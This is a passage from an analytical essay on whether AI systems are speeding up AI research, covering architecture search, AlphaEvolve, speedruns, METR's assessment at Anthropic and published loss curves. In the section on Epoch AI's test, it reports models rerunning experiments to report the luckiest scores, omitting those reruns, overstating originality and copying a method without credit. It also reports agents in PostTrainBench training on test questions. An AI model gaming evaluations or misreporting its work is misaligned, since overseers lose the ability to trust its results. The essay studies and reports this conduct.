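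Naam thinks the loop is weak because real AI research is harder than the benchmarks that AI systems do well on, and because impressive results on those benchmarks bring sharply diminishing practical benefits. He adds that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so labs may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also saw no sign of runaway progress. He still expects AI to improve far faster than nearly any other technology, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

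In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. The estimated doubling of the pace is evidence against the view that nothing has changed, but it does not establish that the loop can sustain itself.

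The need for ever more resources does not necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion, because AI systems would supply the growing amount of research labour it requires. Naam's point is stronger for experiment compute, which the systems could not produce without new chips.

The best reply to Naam's estimate is that the loop should strengthen as AI takes over more of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists human labour as a possible bottleneck when AI agents can help with only some parts of research. If agents greatly speed up half of a researcher's work but not the other half, the researcher finishes at most twice as fast. A weak loop under those conditions is therefore weak evidence of how strong the loop would be once AI can do every task. Full automation would remove the labour bottleneck, but compute for experiments and training would still be short.

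## What AI systems have achieved as AI researchers

AI systems already do much of the engineering in AI research, including writing code, running experiments and making programs faster. They are also getting good at tuning methods that people have already invented. There is much less public evidence that they can find new learning methods as good as the ones people find.

### Architecture search

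Researchers tried to automate the design of neural networks long before AI could write useful code. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google introduced the best-known approach, neural architecture search. One network, the controller, wrote a description of another, including the size of each layer and which layers were connected. The software built this network, trained it to recognize small pictures and tested it on pictures it had not seen. RL then used the test score as a reward, making the controller more likely to write descriptions like the successful ones.

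Google's first large automated search for neural network designs trained 12,800 networks on 800 GPUs over four weeks, which would have taken a single GPU about 61 years. The best network misclassified 3.65% of test images, 0.09 percentage points fewer than a similar network designed by people. A year later, Google searched only for a small building block, which people then stacked into larger networks. That search took 500 GPUs four days, and the resulting network was 1.2 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than the best hand-designed network. In 2018, researchers cut the search time to under 16 hours on one GPU by letting the candidate networks share parameters.

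Hand-designed networks still dominated, mainly because a search could only combine the parts that people gave it. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found in 2019 that choosing networks at random from the same set of parts did about as well as the leading search methods, so much of the success had come from the people who chose the parts. No search had the Transformer among its options. A team at Google designed it by hand in 2017, while colleagues were running searches for better image networks. Later searches started from the Transformer and changed it only modestly. They also had to test candidates in small models, which can hide the benefit of changes that help more at larger scale.

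A few small discoveries are still in use. In 2021, an automated search at Google called Primer found that squaring the output of a common function inside the Transformer made training more efficient. Karpathy's nanochat uses that change.

### AlphaEvolve and faster code

Language models removed the need for a fixed menu of changes, because they can propose any change that can be written as code. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, starts with a working program and a second program that scores it. The system shows a Gemini model some of the best versions so far, and the model suggests changes. The second program scores the resulting versions, and the system keeps the promising ones to build on in the next round.

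Google measured several savings from using AlphaEvolve in its own operations. A rule the system wrote for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Its better way of splitting up large matrix multiplications made that step of Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969.

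A 1% saving is worth a lot of money to Google, but it is small next to ordinary software progress. Google would need about a hundred such savings to match the 2.7-fold annual fall in the compute needed that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. The saving is also different in kind, because Gemini's training still takes the same number of operations and the chips just finish them sooner.

Models have since become far better at speeding up code. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about 3-fold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speedup. A speedup as large as 52-fold is possible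 only because the starting program is slow. If a lab's real training code already uses 40% of its chips' capacity, perfect engineering could make it at most 2.5 times as fast.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists some newer systems that also keep whatever scores best. The Darwin Gödel Machine lets coding agents rewrite their own code and keeps versions according to their scores on programming tests. AIDE2 improves the tools and instructions that an automated experimenter uses. Both change the software around a model without changing how the model learns.

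### Tuning known methods

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Entrants use eight H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text. The starting program, from May 2024, took 45 minutes. By January 2025 people had brought the time below 3 minutes, using less than a tenth of the original 10 billion tokens. Each record comes with its code, so anyone can see which changes helped.

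Some records came from new methods, such as Muon, the newer rule for adjusting parameters. Muon became known through the speedrun, and large developers such as Moonshot have adopted it. Other records came from better settings or engineering, such as doing some of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

People set those early records. In 2025 researchers at Meta turned 19 of the improvements into a test for AI agents. For each one, the agents started with the previous record's program and had to reproduce the improvement that led to the next record. They struggled even with detailed hints. By 2026 the company Prime Intellect had agents running a large automated search over training configurations for the speedrun, and Kirgis and colleagues report that these agents beat the human baseline.

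However, the speedrun is weak evidence about large models. Its 15-fold gain in eight months is much faster than the usual 2-fold to 3-fold a year partly because the first program left out improvements that were already known. The contest measures time on particular chips, so faster code can improve the result as well as better learning can. The model has only about 124 million parameters, and some tricks that help at that size may not help a model a thousand times larger. Entrants also test many changes against the same target, which favours changes that suit it.

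Karpathy ran a similar search on nanochat in March 2026 using a tool called autoresearch. An agent changes the training code, runs a short experiment, keeps the change if the loss improves, and repeats. Latent.Space's *Autoresearch* (2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes on its own and found around 20 that worked together. These cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. Many of them corrected settings that Karpathy had tuned badly or overlooked, and the changes also worked on a model twice as deep as the one the agent had experimented on.

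Agents did worse at post-training, the stage after pretraining. PostTrainBench gives an agent a small pretrained model and ten hours on one GPU to improve the model's scores on a set of tests. According to *ImportAI 449*, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the original models and 51.1% for their developers' own post-trained versions. The developers had far more time and compute, so the comparison favors them. Agents' scores were rising quickly, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 21.5% for GPT-5.2 a few months later. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions.

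### Inventing a training method

A harder test is whether AI can invent a method that beats the existing ones. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two leading models to find something as good as a recent human innovation that neither had seen.

The innovation was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way of learning more from each attempt in reinforcement learning (RL). It addresses the weakness Ord emphasizes, which is that a long attempt yields only a pass or a fail. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, points out that many tasks also return other information, such as an error message explaining why a program crashed. Under SDPO, the model rereads its failed attempt along with the error message, which changes the probability it gives to each token. Training then moves the model toward those new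 probabilities, so it learns something from every token.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and a strong existing method to improve on. They had no internet access and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and at similar training times it achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

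Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When their ideas failed, the models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest scores. If chance typically shifts a score by one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up omitted its own reruns. Both models also described their methods as more original than they were, so a person would have to check everything in the write-ups before relying on them.

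Newer models came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO, which it did not credit. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original.

The comparison is demanding because Epoch AI chose a human project that had succeeded, and many human projects find nothing. Models that fail to match it are not necessarily worse than an average researcher. The runs in which models knew about SDPO are more informative, because those models didn't need an original idea and still couldn't make SDPO work fully. That is partly a failure of engineering and tuning, on a task much less familiar than speeding up code. Owen and Bye add that recent models still score far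 better than models from a year earlier would have.

### Answering open research questions

Unlike Epoch AI's task, the one that Kirgis and colleagues set had no score to improve. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables starts receiving a different kind of data. The people who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' answers as if for the conference.

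Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 for model use and a smaller budget for GPUs. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to handle logistics, such as fixing one software bug, and to ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

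The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the human authors' but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

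The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same problems as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing their approach. If AI reviewers can reliably recognize good research, labs could use their judgments as the reward in RL to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewer can recognize good research or would reject any paper.

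Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents tended to abandon attractive claims in favour of negative results. This may be because they could still write a paper about a negative result, while Epoch AI had asked for a higher score in its test.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the answers. The study is therefore better evidence of how the agents failed than of how often they would. Its clearest finding is that the agents were competent at engineering but made poor decisions about what to try next.

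Agents have done much better on a research problem that came with a score. In April 2026 Anthropic had Claude agents study how well a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

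Models' research judgement may also be improving. *When AI builds itself* describes 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A Claude judge that knew how the session had ended preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's 51% of the time, and preferred Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because the sample includes only cases where the researcher went wrong, it shows that models have improved but not that they choose better than people.

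### AI's share of the work inside companies

Anthropic measures AI's share of its own research by classifying tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By this measure, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Patel. Leading a task means doing most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises. The Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published by KSL, adds that Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

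IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude now leads 26% of internal AI R&D work") reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude investigate how staff carried them out. A separate Claude model then judged the level of automation, so Claude models rated Claude's contribution. The 26% figure also measures Claude's share of the work, which may differ from its share of the progress.

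By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey, the median member of its research teams estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents wrote, so human attention has become a bottleneck.

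Agent use has risen similarly at OpenAI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organization logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June 2026 agents were still doing less than people. Agent use by its heaviest users rose from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during the summer. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* looked at what people produced with such tools and found that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year.

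Outsiders can check little of this. METR (2026) cautions that reports of AI contributions to research are biased toward successes, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks by helping train a smaller model after pretraining, but Kirgis and colleagues note that the release's 81-page technical document does not mention this.

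### Whether cheaper training requires new ideas

If most efficiency gains come from engineering and tuning, today's agents could already considerably reduce the need for compute. Anthropic argues that big ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Patel adds that labs mainly care whether a method works, and can find that out without new theory. He thinks even the Transformer could have come two years earlier, because researchers already knew some of its main ingredients.

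Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the Kirgis study, agree in part. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they expect fast progress on efficiency because it is easy to measure. They doubt that this will lead to explosive progress more broadly, because the parts of research that agents do badly would then limit the overall pace.

The history of software progress gives each side some support. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, which suggests that a few ideas matter most. But the Chinchilla correction came from running many experiments and fitting a curve to the results, which agents could probably do well if asked. Better data, which contributed more than better models in Patel and Han's comparison, also depends heavily on this kind of work.

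Epoch AI's test is the best public evidence against Patel's view. SDPO combined existing ideas and the task had a clear score, conditions under which he expects AI to do well, but the agents found almost nothing. This was a single test with a limited budget. Repeating it with other innovations and newer models would show whether the failure was typical.

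## Whether progress sped up in 2026 because of automation

AI agents that rarely invent anything could still speed up research by doing the rest of the work faster. If so, AI should now be improving faster than it used to. Data from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that it is, at least by some measures, but other things besides automation also changed at these companies in 2025 and 2026.

### OpenAI's loss figures

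On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. AI companies usually keep these numbers secret. Pachocki was willing to give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position because he wanted developers to use loss in shared safety standards.

For years the loss barely changed. It was 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.902 for o3, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve, revealing three very strong internal models"). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that even GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Then the loss dropped quickly, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model. The typical probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from 40% for GPT-4o to 47%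 for Astra.

Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to these figures, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on the method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures") gives METR's range as 4 to 10.

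Scaling laws suggest that steady growth in effective compute should reduce a model's loss by less each year. If the reducible part of the loss is 0.30 and effective compute grows fivefold a year, then on the Chinchilla curve the reducible part shrinks by about 21% a year. The loss falls by 0.065 in the first year, 0.051 in the second and 0.040 in the third. For the falls to get larger, effective compute has to grow at an increasing rate, through bigger training runs, better methods or both.

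### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. The table shows part of the curve, along with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
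| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's loss curve, which 机器之心 describes as turning sharply downward in 2026, steepened much less than OpenAI's. The loss fell by 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and at a rate of 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model of November. That is about twice as fast, but the comparison mixes release dates with internal ones. Anthropic already had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August, before it released Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, with nearly the same loss.

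METR reached a similar view when it updated its analysis. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear, perhaps because Anthropic's loss had kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

The two companies measure loss on different data, so the values are not directly comparable, but the timing of their improvements is still informative. Between mid-2024 and November 2026, each company's lowest loss fell by about 19%, from 0.904 to 0.732 at OpenAI and from 0.279 to 0.225 at Anthropic. By April 2026, Anthropic had made more than half of its improvement and OpenAI only about a sixth. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released that month, still had about the same loss as GPT-4.5 (0.876).

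Kaplan also said that Anthropic's capability gains in recent years had come mostly from algorithmic progress, so training compute is a much worse guide to a model's ability than loss is. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, provided it did not limit the pace of its research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need it.

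IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute") reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks capabilities could improve faster as AI takes on more algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow.

The disclosure covers most but not all of the 2026 models. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov argues that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and now thinks the figure may be about a quarter of that. He also estimates that methods new in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP without these methods, a developer using them could match it with 10²⁶ FLOP.

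### Why capability scores show no such break

OpenAI's benchmark scores rose only slightly faster after the break in the loss data, though one might expect a much larger change if its base models really began improving seven times as fast. Epoch AI gives the leading model an ECI of 153.1 in November 2025, 156.2 in early February 2026 and 162.5 in June, which is a rate of 15 points a year before the break and 18 points a year after it. Each score is uncertain by about 3 points, so even this small speedup may be noise.

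Loss reflects a model before RL, so it misses gains like the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was a better predictor than o3 but less capable. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had equal losses, but their scores differed by 10.5 points.

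In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress does not show up as lower loss. Among open reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, ECI still rose about half as fast as it did at the open frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other training data. He is unsure whether it applies to closed models like OpenAI's.

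On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a more specific reason for the mismatch, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example by reasoning at length before they answer. Loss doesn't capture this skill because it measures the prediction of one token at a time. Models can write as much as they need when tested for ECI and METR's own capability index, so both scores reflect the skill. A lab could therefore raise its models' scores for two years by teaching them to reason, then keep raising the scores at the same rate by improving the base model, and only the loss would show the switch.

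The researchers present this as a possible explanation, in a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. It fits OpenAI's history well, and it means that the faster fall in loss may have sustained OpenAI's progress without speeding it up much overall.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI itself is speeding up progress comes from Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

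METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies mainly on AECI scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

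Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

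Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's figures were close to METR's. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in the private version, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but says they may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

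### Five explanations

People have proposed at least five causes for these changes. They make different predictions:

| Proposed cause | OpenAI's faster fall in loss | Anthropic's faster rise in AECI | What should happen next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated research | could explain the later part | could explain much of it | progress keeps speeding up as AI does more of the work |
| A backlog of human research | explains the timing well | does not address it | OpenAI's loss falls more slowly once the backlog is used up |
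| A delayed effect of RL | cannot explain it | could explain much of it | scores rise steadily at the new pace |
| Larger training runs | could explain much of it | could explain a one-time jump | progress slows between increases in size |
| A measurement artifact | could exaggerate it | could exaggerate it | other tests show a smaller change |

**Automated research** with heavy use of agents came too late to start the acceleration at OpenAI or Anthropic, though it could have sustained it. The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster in February 2026, and researchers must have chosen the methods for those models months earlier. As late as June, agents at OpenAI were still doing less work than people. At Anthropic, Claude led under 1% of research and development in February. Researchers at both companies were already using AI to write code before February, which may have helped start the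 acceleration.

The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with earlier forecasts. In March the median member of Anthropic's research teams thought AI had raised their output about fourfold. In Davidson and Houlden's central case, four times the labour makes software progress about 1.5 times as fast. If software accounts for half of normal progress and growing compute for the other half, overall progress would be only about 1.25 times as fast. For overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast with compute growing as before, software progress would have to be 2.8 times as fast, which in their model requires about 30 times the labour. So either extra labour helps more than Davidson and Houlden assumed, or something besides AI contributed a good deal.

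**A backlog of human research** is the default explanation for OpenAI's progress in 2026, according to gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime, and then trained a few progressively larger models on chips it already had. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been enough time.

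GPT-4.5's loss supports the claim that something had gone wrong. A later model reached a loss of 0.732 on OpenAI's code, so the irreducible loss is at most that, and at least 0.172 of GPT-4o's loss was reducible. On the Chinchilla curve, ten times the compute should have removed 29% of the reducible loss, or at least 0.05. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the compute of GPT-4, but its loss was only 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. This comparison assumes that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had similar losses and that the Chinchilla exponents roughly hold for code. Anthropic's steadier curve also supports the claim, because a company without a backlog would have had nothing to release all at once.

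If gw is right, the average over the whole period better reflects the underlying pace. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.057 a year, well under half of METR's rate for 2026. But a backlog at OpenAI would not explain why Anthropic's scores rose faster.

**A delayed effect of RL** might explain those scores. nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the frontier ECI trend became about twice as steep in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Taken separately, each company sped up only once. The 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's came a year later, also by a factor of about 2, in both the public ECI scores and AECI. Since nobody credits coding agents with the first acceleration, nostalgebraist asks why large-scale RL, which Anthropic may have adopted later, wouldn't also explain the second.

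There is decent evidence that RL and longer reasoning caused the first break. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures of capability. The exception was an index built from a test that allows five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent RL has not focused on that setting. This explanation also fits METR's view that causes other than AI contributed in late 2025.

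But Anthropic was already gaining from something other than pretraining well before its break. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.6 points higher than Claude 3.6 Sonnet with the same loss. Anthropic may have begun using RL on a large scale only later that year, but it has not published the compute figures that would show this. A late start with RL also could not have lowered OpenAI's pretraining loss, because OpenAI measures that loss on base models.

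**Larger training runs** are hard to rule out as an explanation for the fall in OpenAI's loss, because its chart plots loss against date rather than compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot with training compute on the x-axis. Without it, estimates of the compute needed depend heavily on the assumed irreducible loss on OpenAI's code. If that is 0.6, the Chinchilla curve implies that getting from o3's loss to Astra's takes 65 times the effective compute. If it is 0.3, the factor is only 6. Starting from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even a factor of 65 comes to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a third of the training compute Nesov thought the Abilene site could provide in 2026. So OpenAI could have achieved much of the fall with larger training runs and no unusual progress in methods.

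At Anthropic, larger model size probably explains a jump in scores but not all of the acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the scores fit quite well with a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If a single line is fitted to the same data, part of the jump shows up as a faster trend. METR's report rejects a jump alone as the explanation, and dprkay's version also keeps most of the acceleration.

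Ord suspects **a measurement artifact** in OpenAI's chart. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits using a small amount of held-out code. The chart also may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a file contains 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 900 under the new one. Two models that predict the whole file equally well might each have a total loss of 900, but the average per token would be 0.9 with the old tokenizer and 1.0 with the new one. The change could therefore have hidden real progress before 2026 and made the earlier line too flat. It could not have caused the later fall unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

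The choice of test data is a more serious worry for 2026. Raschka mentions that some remaining pretraining gains may come from working out how much code to include. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better but may not improve as much at anything else. OpenAI could test this by publishing the same models' losses on other kinds of text.

Anthropic's AECI scores are safer for comparing Claude with earlier Claude models than with rivals. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings but tested OpenAI's models with their public ones.

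At OpenAI, the backlog and larger training runs together fit the evidence best, because they explain both the long flat stretch and the sudden fall. AI assistance probably explains some of the acceleration at Anthropic, but the 80% figure depends on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### What METR's findings imply for an intelligence explosion

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings at face value and concludes that AI will automate its own research sooner than he had expected. He examines in three steps the separate question of whether progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

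In the first step, more capable models do more research work. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to. Capability scores rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress, but the amount of useful AI labour grew far more than he would have predicted from that rise.

In the second step, more labour produces more research even though experiment compute is limited. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed while its training compute kept growing at the same rate. That counts against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without faster growth in compute. It does not test the more moderate view that scarce compute would cap progress at several times today's pace, or show what would happen if training runs stopped growing. METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months but was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific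 bottlenecks. Davidson changed his mind only slightly on this step.

In the third link, more research produces more capable models. If causes other than AI made progress easier in late 2025, the same research effort brought larger gains than before. Davidson therefore raises his estimate of this link's strength a little. He argues that people who doubt AI's role should raise theirs more, because something must have made progress faster, but not if other inputs, such as hiring or experiment compute, increased a lot.

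That exception should be wider. If Anthropic sped up partly because it adopted large-scale RL late, it can make that gain only once. The gain would raise the measured return on research for a year or two without strengthening the feedback loop. Davidson does not find the evidence overwhelming and thinks the outcome "could still go either way".

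## How much understanding of the methods is needed

AI progress sped up in 2026 even though nobody has a theory of why the training methods work so well. Developers have evidently managed without that kind of understanding, but they may need other kinds.

### Four kinds of understanding

A **theory of intelligence** would explain what makes a system intelligent, so that engineers could design one from first principles. No such theory exists, and AI has progressed so far without one. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes AI as grown more than designed, because it comes mainly from repeating a simple optimization step with an enormous amount of compute.

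A **theory of why a training method works** would explain, for example, why a network that could memorize its training text also learns patterns that apply to new text. Pachocki writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of this and probably won't have one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. Engineers often use methods they can't explain. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, became standard in image recognition soon after 2015. Its inventors thought it worked by keeping each layer's inputs stable. In 2018, researchers at MIT made those inputs unstable again, and the networks still trained about as well.

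**Practical knowledge** covers which designs, data and settings work, and how the results change with scale. Progress needs this knowledge. Without the Chinchilla correction, for example, developers today would waste most of the compute in a large training run. But practical knowledge can be shallow. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team as saying that loss falls predictably and that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

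**Knowledge of what a trained model has learned** includes what the model can do, how it does it and how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. Pachocki compares the study of trained models to neuroscience, in which researchers can explain small mechanisms but not the whole brain. Developers can train a more capable model without such knowledge, but they can't be sure what it will be able to do or how it will behave. Mowshowitz reports that after OpenAI published its loss figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for over twenty years, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

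### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument that AI needs little human insight comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, so they try to improve their systems by building in what people know. This helps at first, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and simple methods that can use more of it eventually outperform those that rely on built-in knowledge.

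Sutton gives several examples:

- **Chess.** Many researchers tried to capture how strong players think. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves.
- **Go.** Researchers spent years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game. About 20 years after Deep Blue, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves beat the best players.
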